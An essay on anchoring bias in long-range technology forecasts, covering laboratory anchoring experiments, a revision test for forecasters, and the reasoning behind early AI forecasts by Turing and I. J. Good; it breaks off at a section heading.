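# Anchoring in long-range technology forecasts and what it implies for predictions about AI

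## What anchoring is and how it can enter a long-range forecast

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they already have in mind. That number, called the anchor, may have nothing to do with the question. Psychologists have mostly studied anchoring with questions whose answers they could look up. In long-range technology forecasts, those made for ten years or more ahead, nobody can look up the answer and there is little evidence. Forecasters also nearly always have some number at hand, such as a published date, a round figure like twenty years, or today's price.

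Long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) go back decades. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of the early ones for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that some of the field's first researchers thought machines with roughly human-level abilities might take only a couple of decades to build. Such machines did not arrive on that schedule. Anchoring is one of several possible reasons for errors like this, and the main difficulty is telling the reasons apart.

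### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune that looked random but was rigged to stop only at 10 or 65. Subjects first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from that number. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

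Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this kind of demonstration into a method of measurement. One group estimates a quantity without seeing any anchor. The experimenters then pick a low and a high anchor from the spread of those answers (the 15th and 85th percentiles) and put them to fresh groups. The usual measure of the effect is the anchoring index, which *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* defines as the gap between the two groups' median estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel of fortune:

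(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the groups' estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. Here the estimates ended up a little over a third as far apart as the anchors. Later studies have found anchoring in many settings, though the size of the effect varies.

An anchor can also come from a person's own incomplete calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the students worked out the first few steps and then adjusted upward by far too little. This experiment is arguably closer to technology forecasting than the wheel experiment is,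 since a forecaster who extrapolates a growing quantity in their head faces much the same task.

Psychologists still disagree about how anchoring works. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, favor the explanation that asking whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then shape the estimate. They also found traces of the effect in a follow-up that began five days later. That is a long time for a laboratory effect, but very short compared with the thirty years a forecast may stay in print.

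Nobody can compute an anchoring index for the forecasters of 1960, because no experimenter gave half of them the year 1975 as an anchor and the other half 2050. The best anyone can do is work out what traces anchoring would have left in the historical record and look for them.

### When staying near a number is sound

The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so any shift toward it was an error. Most numbers that forecasters see carry some information, so anchoring on one is a bias only when the forecaster shifts toward it more than that information justifies.

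Forecasters also choose some starting numbers on purpose, and these are better called reference points. A reference point might be the computing power of the brain, or a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, treats starting from an available base rate as good practice. A reference point can still mislead, since the base rate may come from the wrong class of events. In that case the problem is the choice of number, and adjusting further from it out of a general fear of anchoring would be a poor way to fix it.

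The same goes for sticking close to an earlier forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 expects some technology in 2010, with a standard error of 10 years. A new, independent study estimates 2030, with a standard error of 20 years. The textbook way to combine the two is to weight each date by one over the square of its standard error, which gives weights of 1/100 and 1/400, or four to one. The combined date is 0.8 × 2010 + 0.2 × 2030 = 2014, so the forecaster should move by only four years even though the new estimate is 20 years later. Jumping to 2030 would give the old date too little weight. Moving only to 2011 would give it too much, although to an outsider both 2011 and 2014 would look stubborn.

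### Three anchors and what each would leave in the record

A technology forecaster may anchor on a published date, either their own or someone else's. If they anchored on it completely, they would never revise it, and would predict the year 2000 in 1970, 1980 and 1990 alike. With partial anchoring, they would revise the date, but by less than the evidence warranted.

Another possible anchor is a customary forecast distance, the number of years between the making of a prediction and the date it names. The distance usually suggested is twenty years. Carrigan (2023), in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's explanation from his book *Superintelligence*: twenty years is near enough to hold attention and far enough off to allow for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine now. If forecasters anchored on this distance,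 the predicted date would move back one year every year, so a forecast made in 1970 would name 1990 and one made in 1980 would name 2000. Bostrom's reasons explain why someone might choose twenty years deliberately, which is not anchoring. Anchoring would happen later, when other forecasters had heard "twenty years" so often that their own estimates started there.

Real forecasts need not match either pattern. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed his guess back by about sixteen years, from 1978 to about 1994.

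The remaining anchor is today's value of the quantity being forecast, or its current rate of growth. In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that people extend the future along a straight line while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so prophecies usually turn out far too conservative. If a quantity stands at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year, a forecaster who projects this year's gain of 10 along a straight line will predict 300 in twenty years, but compound growth gives 673. After ten years the quantity has reached 259, and the same method now predicts about 519 for the same target year, which is closer but still too low. This anchor therefore produces a series of forecasts that repeatedly underestimate change, with predictions that are too low for rising computing power and too high for falling costs.

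This anchor leads people to underestimate how fast machines improve, so the dates they name for human-level machines will be too late. The founders' dates were too early, so if anchoring was behind them, the anchor must have been a different one.

### The revision test

A revision is the change a forecaster makes to an earlier forecast of the same thing. Revisions can show that a forecaster gave the earlier forecast too much weight, even when nobody knows what the right forecast would have been.

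Write F(t) for the forecast made at time t, and E(t) for the estimate that all the evidence available at time t warrants. E(t) already gives older evidence its proper weight, as in the 2014 example. Now let the forecaster lean on the previous forecast more than that:

F(t) = w F(t−1) + (1 − w) E(t)

The weight w measures the excess. At w = 0 the forecaster follows the evidence, and at w = 1 the forecast never moves. Subtracting the same equation for the previous period gives the revision, R(t) = F(t) − F(t−1):

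R(t) = w R(t−1) + (1 − w) [E(t) − E(t−1)]

The term in square brackets is the change in the warranted estimate. Nobody can predict it, because any reason to expect a change would already be part of the evidence. So on average, the next revision equals w times the last one. If w is above zero, successive revisions tend to go in the same direction, and an observer who knows the forecaster's habits can predict them.

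In an invented example, a forecaster in 2000 expects a technology to arrive in 2020, and the evidence supports that date. In 2001, bad news moves the date the evidence supports to 2036, and no further evidence appears. The forecaster has w = 0.5.

| Year of forecast | Warranted date | Forecast with w = 0.5 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 | 2020 | – |
| 2001 | 2036 | 2028 | +8 |
| 2002 | 2036 | 2032 | +4 |
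| 2003 | 2036 | 2034 | +2 |
| 2004 | 2036 | 2035 | +1 |

A forecaster with w = 0 would have moved the forecast by sixteen years in 2001 and then stopped, whereas this one responds to the same news through a series of smaller revisions.

The economist William Nordhaus brought the test into forecasting research. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus 1987), he argued that if a forecaster uses all the information in past forecasts, their revisions will not correlate with earlier ones. He found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. He chose repeated forecasts of one fixed event because they can provide a more powerful test than forecasts of different events, according to the working-paper version (Nordhaus 1985).

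A positive result shows that forecasters revise their forecasts too slowly, but it doesn't show why. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, which covers about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982, raises the possibility that forecasters avoid large, rapid changes and drift toward a consensus. A forecaster who understands the evidence clearly could still do that to avoid looking erratic.

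The test also needs adjusting when the anchor is a customary distance. A forecaster who always answers "twenty years" moves the predicted date exactly one year later every year. These revisions are perfectly predictable, but they never vary, so their correlation is undefined. In that case, the test should be whether the average revision differs from zero.

Even that can mislead when the event has not happened yet. A reader's comment on the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives the example of a waterfall that may or may not lie ahead. Each mile without one is a good reason to think it less likely, right up to the edge. Expected dates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a technology has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, whatever happened before, so the average wait is always twenty years. After a year, there is a 95 percent chance that it has not arrived and the expected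 date becomes one year later, and a 5 percent chance that it has arrived, nineteen years earlier than expected. These changes balance on average (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19), so the forecaster has made no error. But anyone who checks the record before the technology arrives will see only the date moving later. For human-level AI, a forecast date that moves one year later every year is therefore weak evidence of anchoring by itself. Forecasts of something that people can measure every year, such as a cost, do not have this problem.

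The test is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs the same people to answer the same question repeatedly, and most old AI predictions are one-off remarks by different people. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that questions the same AI experts over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the panel as a way to track how individuals update.

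### Rival explanations

Optimism about a hoped-for technology can make a forecast date too early without any anchor. An anchor can make a date too early or too late, because it draws estimates toward itself from either side. But anchoring can also produce errors that look like optimism. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 percent red (a probability of 0.48) over drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (0.50). They attributed this to anchoring on the 90 percent. A forecaster who thinks a machine needs seven breakthroughs, each of them likely, could similarly overestimate the chance of achieving them all.

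Selection can skew a set of forecasts because some people are more likely than others to make or publicize them. Muehlhauser raises the possibility that most early AI scientists were more sceptical than the famous optimists and had less reason to write about it. The research group AI Impacts distinguishes two such biases. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who predict early dates are more likely to publicize them, and estimates the difference at less than a decade for median predictions. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to enter the field, and estimates that bias at decades. If the larger estimate is roughly right, selection could produce a good part of the early error even if nobody was anchored.

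Bostrom adds that twenty years may be close to the time left in a typical forecaster's career, so a failed bold prediction would do limited damage to their reputation. Muehlhauser found that even high-profile long-range forecasting studies had apparently never checked their forecasts afterwards. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, covers a related suspicion, the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict welcome technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If the law holds, older forecasters should name nearer dates than younger ones, a difference that a shared twenty-year habit would not produce.

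Vague definitions make it hard to tell whether a forecast was wrong. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Vagueness can also look like anchoring, because a forecaster can keep the same date and quietly change what is supposed to happen by then.

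Forecasts can also be wrong simply because people don't know the future. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". Ignorance should scatter errors widely, and it gives no reason for estimates to follow an irrelevant number. But people who know little also have little knowledge to correct for an anchor, so ignorance and anchoring probably occur together, and we can't cleanly separate them using old forecasts. Separating them requires giving different numbers to comparable people and comparing their answers.

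## Laboratory experiments on anchoring

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combined the results of 2,601 comparisons like the one in the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the standard deviation of the estimates within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. If estimates follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that a random person from the high-anchor group will give a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no anchoring.

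Journals tend to publish striking results, which can inflate an average like this one, but the effect stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for that. The effect also varied widely. About 94 percent of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation.

### Random numbers and informative ones

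The effect was weaker, and sometimes absent, when the anchor was a random number or measured something other than what the question asked about. The same was true of incidental anchoring, where people merely happen to see the number. In a well-known example described in Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's review chapter *Anchoring effect*, people who had copied out five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579 gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years than people who had copied out words. Later work has cast doubt on such results. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* found small effects and signs of publication bias in the incidental anchoring literature. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (2021), Röseler, Schütz and colleagues twice failed to reproduce an effect from numbers flashed too briefly for people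 to notice.

Studies of random numbers that people do notice have also had mixed results. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that a random number affected how much people would pay for ordinary goods. When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure, they found very weak anchoring for goods and none for lotteries, as Collins recounts in *Replicating anchoring effects*. So the most famous demonstration of anchoring, the wheel of fortune, used a kind of anchor that has less effect than others on average.

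The effects of anchors that look informative have replicated much better. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the anchoring procedure of Jacowitz and Kahneman was among those that replicated. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post that works through the data, notes that the anchoring effects were larger than in the original study, while most other effects were smaller. It also points out that the original experimenters asked people whether, for example, the population of Chicago was above or below the anchor, while Klein and colleagues told them which it was, so the anchor gave them real information.

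The numbers that old technology forecasters had in mind were rarely random. A forecaster in 1965 who had read a colleague's prediction of 1985 had a plausible expert answer to the same question, and the experiments suggest that this kind of anchor moves people most. But the strong effect of informative anchors combines bias with sensible use of evidence. Experiments with random numbers measure bias alone, and they find a weak effect. The 0.825 therefore can't serve as an estimate of how biased the old forecasts were.

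### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The experiments in a meta-analysis differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a more direct test with 1,968 people, in which the researchers varied the conditions themselves. They preregistered their plan before they had the data.

Anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind while estimating (cognitive load) and when the anchors were more extreme. It was weaker when the anchor was less relevant to the question, when researchers used techniques meant to counter the bias, and among people who felt they knew more about the subject. More extreme anchors can shift estimates further even if people give them no more weight. For example, if people always move a third of the way toward an anchor, moving the anchors further apart also moves the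 estimates further apart.

In the meta-analysis, experiments that paid people for accuracy tended to find less anchoring, but in the preregistered study, payment made little or no difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that reported both projects together, notes the same discrepancy. The preregistered result is stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the experiments in the meta-analysis that paid for accuracy may also have used different questions or recruited different people. Forecasters may therefore be influenced by an anchor even when they strongly want to be right.

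Anchoring seems to be stronger when people are more uncertain. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2022) reports 11 preregistered experiments in which 3,552 adults judged things such as hotel prices and the number of dots in a picture. Anchoring was stronger for larger quantities, which are harder to judge precisely and so have a wider range of plausible answers. Uncertainty did not produce anchoring by itself, but it amplified it. The date when an unbuilt technology will arrive also has a very wide range of plausible answers. If the finding applies to forecasts of such dates, which nobody has tested, long-range forecasts should be unusually easy to anchor.

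### Competing explanations

Aldrovandi (2026), in *Anchoring effects*, lists three explanations that psychologists still debate: insufficient adjustment, selective accessibility and scale distortion.

Epley and Gilovich described the first explanation, adjustment, as a loop. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they move away from it and check again, stopping as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a forecaster considers any date from 1990 to 2040 plausible. Starting from 1980, they will stop near 1990, and starting from 2100, they will stop near 2040. Mussweiler and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why plausible anchors also shift estimates in experiments. An anchor of 2010, for example, would give this forecaster no reason to adjust. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust only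 from numbers they come up with themselves and know to be wrong, such as 0°C when asked for the freezing point of vodka, but later researchers abandoned that restriction.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure was above or below some number. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer with high anchors than with low ones, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long. The gap was 1,629 km for people with a two-minute limit and 1,507 km for people without one, a difference well within chance. In another study, 368 people answered classic questions, such as how many members the United Nations has, and half of them had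 only seven seconds to answer. Anchoring was again strong, and the time limit made no detectable difference.

The remaining two studies used quicker ways of answering, and neither showed the usual anchoring effect. When 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, they adjusted too far from the anchor, so high anchors led to lower estimates. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of letters on a screen, the anchor had no significant effect. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

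Röseler and colleagues concluded that psychologists should discard the model in its current form, and suggested that people may adjust back and forth rather than in one direction. Their case is good but not conclusive, because the model does not specify how long adjustment takes, and on the main check question in the river study, people with the time limit did not report hurrying more than the others. The results on cognitive load are also mixed. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that load strengthens anchoring, and concluded that its results best fit adjustment theories and theories based on uncertainty. But *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022) reported three replications with 653 people and found no effect of load.

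Mussweiler and colleagues proposed and defend selective accessibility, the idea that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Its best direct evidence came from an experiment in which people compared the average price of a German car with either 20,000 or 40,000 marks. Those who saw the high price were then quicker to recognize words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those who saw the low price were quicker to recognize words linked to cheap cars. *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* reported the experiment, and Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result from that paper. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified.

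If scale distortion explains anchoring, the anchor changes how people use numbers but not what they believe about the thing they are estimating. Someone who has just thought about the year 2100 may feel that 2040 is soon, and so give a later date to express the same vague belief that something will happen "fairly soon". Some experimenters found no anchoring when the anchor and the answer were in different units, which supports this explanation. But in one experiment, anchoring persisted even after people made several other comparisons on the same scale, which should have undone the distortion.

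These explanations have different practical implications. If people stop adjusting too soon, a forecaster with months to think should do better than a student with ten seconds. If an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, months of thinking might only produce more of them. If it distorts the scale, the forecaster's date may be wrong even though their picture of the technology is unaffected. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, so anchoring is best treated as an observed regularity. No theory is reliable enough to predict how it behaves in untested conditions.

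### Judges, estate agents and software developers

Most anchoring experiments use students or online volunteers, who have little reason to know the answers, but anchors have also influenced experts. In one study that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read the file of a rape case and decided on a sentence. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months, and the judges knew that a computer science student had played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer on average. That difference is about 0.36 of the 22-month gap between the demands, which is close to the anchoring index for the wheel of fortune, although it is based on average sentences rather than medians. The demands influenced law students to a similar degree.

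Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents a ten-page booklet with all the information they would normally use to value a house. The booklets differed in the listing price, which was $65,900 (below the house's appraised value) in some and $83,900 (above it) in others. The agents' valuations moved toward whichever price they had seen. Because a listing price normally carries some information about a house's value, this experiment is closer to the forecaster's situation than the judges' case is, but it is also weaker evidence of bias.

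Software developers' estimates of how long work will take are closer still to technology forecasts. *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) reviews experiments in which the expectations of customers or managers shifted developers' estimates. Developers with longer careers were less affected, but their estimates were still biased. The effect was fairly small in a field experiment with outsourcing companies, which knew that accurate estimates might bring them more work.

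Researchers can also measure how much a number influences a single expert. They record the expert's first estimate, show them someone else's, and record the revised one. The "weight of advice" is how far the expert moved toward the advice, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies how AI suggestions affect judgments in pathology, warns that the common practice of cutting off values below 0 or above 1 can hide the true size of the effect. A Delphi survey, in which experts see the group's earlier answers between rounds and may change their own, produces the numbers needed to calculate this weight. But the weight would not distinguish an expert who was anchored from one who sensibly deferred to better-informed colleagues.

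### Warnings and "consider the opposite"

Telling people about anchoring does little to prevent it. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments in which people were told that an anchor would distort their answers, and in which direction, but were influenced just as much. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* also found no benefit from warnings. Lorko and colleagues write that awareness may reduce the effect but does not eliminate it, citing Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018).

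A more specific instruction works better. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had people consider reasons why the anchor might be wrong, which weakened its influence. They derived the technique from selective accessibility, reasoning that if an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, people can compensate by looking for facts that don't. The theory's later problems don't necessarily count against the technique, since both the meta-analysis and the preregistered study found that techniques meant to counter anchoring reduce it on average.

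A forecaster who has just read that human-level AI is twenty years away could use the technique by listing what might make it take fifty years and what might make it take five. Both lists matter because an anchor can be too early or too late. The technique doesn't indicate how far to move from the anchor, though, and a forecaster can move too far from an informative one.

### Estimating the same task three times

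In nearly all of these experiments, participants make only one estimate, whereas forecasters often return to the same question for years without learning whether they were right. The experiment by Lorko and colleagues is the closest parallel, because participants made the same kind of estimate three times and never found out how accurate they had been.

In each of three rounds, the 93 participants, at a university in Sydney, judged whether inequalities between two-digit numbers were true or false until they had given 400 correct answers. Before each round they estimated how long the task would take. They could earn up to 4.50 Australian dollars a round for an accurate estimate, less five cents for every second of error. The room had no clocks or phones. Before the first round only, one group was asked whether the task would take less or more than 3 minutes, another group was asked the same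 question about 20 minutes, and a control group was not asked. Lorko and colleagues took the two anchors from the low and high ends of the control group's estimates, so neither was absurd.

The table gives the median estimates in seconds, along with an anchoring index worked out from them (the anchors were 1,020 seconds apart).

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the 3-minute anchor | 330 | 345 | 420 |
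| Estimate with no anchor | 480 | 600 | 550 |
| Estimate after the 20-minute anchor | 890 | 870 | 780 |
| Anchoring index | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The anchors had no detectable effect on how long the task actually took. In every group, the median time was roughly 700 seconds in the first round and 600 in the third. By the third round, participants had already done the task twice, but the high-anchor group's median estimate was still nearly twice the low-anchor group's. One participant who had seen the 3-minute anchor estimated 150, 180 and 180 seconds for rounds that each took about 600.

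The influence weakened over time. By the third round the index had fallen by about a third, and the low-anchor group no longer differed significantly from the control group, though the high-anchor group still did. Lorko and colleagues advise caution about that difference, partly because an estimate can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. An anchor can offset optimism as well as add to it, and the high anchor made estimates more accurate at first. People without an anchor underestimated how long the first round would take by 164 seconds on average, whereas those who had seen the 20-minute anchor overestimated it by only 77.

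The anchor may also have affected how people remembered the length of the task, which could partly explain why experience didn't fully correct their estimates. After the third round, participants estimated how long that round had taken. The median answers were 360 seconds in the low-anchor group, 590 in the control group and 735 in the high-anchor group. Lorko and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy on this question and dropped ten implausibly low answers, but the difference between the groups is clear.

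Lorko and colleagues also looked for anchoring on a person's own first estimate, which they call self-anchoring. They split the control group into the 14 people with the lowest first estimates and the 13 with the highest. The low half's median estimates over the three rounds were 330, 430 and 420 seconds, and the high half's were 800, 810 and 710, although both halves worked at about the same speed. Self-anchoring resembles what a forecaster might do after publishing a date, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the 3-minute and 20-minute anchors because the first estimates were not randomly assigned. Some people may have a poor sense of how long a minute is, and they would give high or low answers every time even if they had forgotten their earlier ones. Showing that the first estimate influenced the later ones would require an experiment that changed it.

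Lorko and colleagues used the participants' average completion time in one round as the forecast for the next. This simple method was more accurate than the participants' own estimates 69 percent of the time, and in the third round its average error was 128 seconds, compared with 227 seconds for the participants. The method requires completed cases, which project managers usually have, but someone predicting the first human-level AI has none and must choose some other class of events as a base rate.

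The experiment didn't test whether feedback removes anchoring. Lorko and colleagues left feedback out because they expected it to make the effect disappear, and they say that this still needs a proper test. Other experiments with repeated rounds had mixed results. In the 2018 version of their paper, Lorko and colleagues describe one in which people named the payment they would accept for listening to annoying sounds. Their anchored prices did not converge with repetition, even when they bid against each other. In another, where people traded baseball cards, prices had converged by the third period. Neither the sounds nor the cards have a true price, so these experiments can show whether an anchor's influence lasts but not whether anyone's estimate became more accurate.

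### From minutes to decades

Participants in the Sydney experiment spent about 45 minutes in the laboratory. The longest delay in the experiments that Mussweiler and colleagues review is one week, about a thousandth of twenty years. The index fell over three rounds, which might suggest that anchors wear off quickly, but those participants saw the anchor only once. A forecaster may see the same published date repeatedly, in articles, talks and other people's forecasts, which could make its effect last longer. Forecasters also see rival dates and real news about the technology, which the experiment excluded and which could weaken the anchor. No experiment shows which of these effects is stronger.

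A few experiments have used questions whose answers nobody knew yet, such as the one about cancer over the next 40 years and others on the likelihood of nuclear war. They show that a number can shift a judgment about the distant future as someone makes it, but not whether the shift would last until the person next considered the question.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most laboratory tasks can't reliably measure how prone a particular person is to anchoring. Even if one of the early AI researchers had taken such a test, the score would be little help in judging their forecasts.

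Converting the average effect into years also requires knowing how widely forecasters' dates would have varied without an anchor. If the standard deviation of those dates was 10 years, a g of 0.825 would put a high-anchor group about 8 years later than a low-anchor group. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the gap would be about 25 years. The only dates available for estimating that spread are the published ones, and if forecasters were anchored on one another's predictions, those dates are already closer together than they would otherwise have been.

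## What forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s wrote about machine intelligence

Several early forecasters gave reasons as well as dates. Anchoring explains little about a date that follows from the forecaster's reasons, but it is one possible source of a date that doesn't.

### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 percent by guessing. A machine could meet this standard and still be unable to do most of what people do, so Turing was forecasting something easier than human-level AI.

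Turing began with the brain's storage capacity, which estimates put at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the low end and thought that people used only a very small fraction of that capacity for higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ digits (125 megabytes), at least against a blind interrogator. Engineers could already have built a store of 10⁷ digits. Speed was no obstacle, because the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster.

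That left programming. Turing produced about 1,000 digits of program a day, and reckoned that about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if nothing went into the wastepaper basket:

10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 days of work

1,000,000 days ÷ 60 workers ÷ 50 years ≈ 333 days a year for each worker

The sum is right if the workers take about a month off each year, counting weekends. With 250 working days a year, the job needs eighty people.

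However, Turing assumed the fifty years and calculated the number of workers from it. By the same arithmetic, 600 people would finish in five years. His memory estimate doesn't give a date either, since he didn't say how fast memory would grow. He also wanted a faster method than employing sixty workers. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, but didn't estimate how long it would take to find such a program.

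Turing gave his date both as fifty years away and as the end of the century, which in 1950 meant the same thing. The round number could have been an anchor, or he could have chosen it as a loose way of saying that the goal was far off but achievable. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, said that Turing intended it as propaganda to make people take intelligent machines seriously. Someone who wants to persuade has a motive to name an early date, though fifty years would be a restrained choice.

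By 2000, an ordinary home computer had roughly the memory that Turing specified. No program could play the imitation game to his standard until the 2020s, and the ones that did used far more memory.

### Good's lizard

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a much earlier date for a much more powerful machine. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, argued from evolution:

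1. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only a million of those years passed in human form.
2. The main problem is therefore to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
3. What handicaps a small lizard is its small brain. Anyone who could build the lizard could probably build the equivalent of a baby, "at many times the expense".
4. A further small percentage on the cost would buy a baby Newton, or better.
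5. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively.

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) gives his cost estimate as $10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good added that machines might be useful only for jobs like retrieving information and translating, but he thought this unlikely.

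In his first two steps, Good treats evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. If evolution needed about 3 billion years to produce a baby, the last million years were about 0.03 percent of the work. But the ancestors of lizards and mammals separated roughly 320 million years ago, so by Good's own measure about a tenth of the work remains after building a lizard. The million-year figure would instead support the less reassuring claim that the main problem is to build something like an early ape-man.

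Evolutionary time is a doubtful measure of engineering difficulty, even with the right animal. For most of those billions of years life consisted of single cells, and a machine builder can skip much of what evolution did then. An ability may also appear late because it depended on something else, or because it wasn't useful earlier, and neither reason makes it hard to engineer. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and counted this as a reason for optimism. The proportions in the lizard argument would still hold if evolution had wasted time at a constant rate, but there is no reason to think it did.

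The third step switches from time to brain size. It assumes that a baby's brain differs from a lizard's mainly in quantity, which money can buy. In a note, Good considered the objection that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organization, which would explain why people aren't more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. He also passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural nets with too few components may be very misleading, which is a serious difficulty for a plan that begins with a brain as small as a lizard's.

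Good returned to brain size in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they are not, the number of neurons can't be a reliable measure of intelligence.

Neither time nor brain size is evidence of how many years engineers will need, so even if every step of the lizard argument is correct, a lizard-level machine could arrive in 1970 or 2170.

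### The price of a neuron

In the 1965 paper, Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost $100 billion, supposing ten dollars per artificial neuron. That is 200 times the $500 million figure, which works out at five cents for each of the roughly 10 billion neurons he took the human cortex to have.

Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported a third figure, an estimate of more than $1 quintillion (10¹⁸ dollars) for duplicating the brain at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. The total does not fit the article's other numbers. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each, the average Burck gives, would cost about $10 billion at those prices. The total would reach $1 quintillion only if every cell connected to every other.

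All three estimates started from about 10 billion neurons, yet the highest is two billion times the lowest. The neuron count was a roughly correct reference point, but it constrained the estimates very little because they depended so much on the price and on how many connections mattered.

### Anthropology at the time

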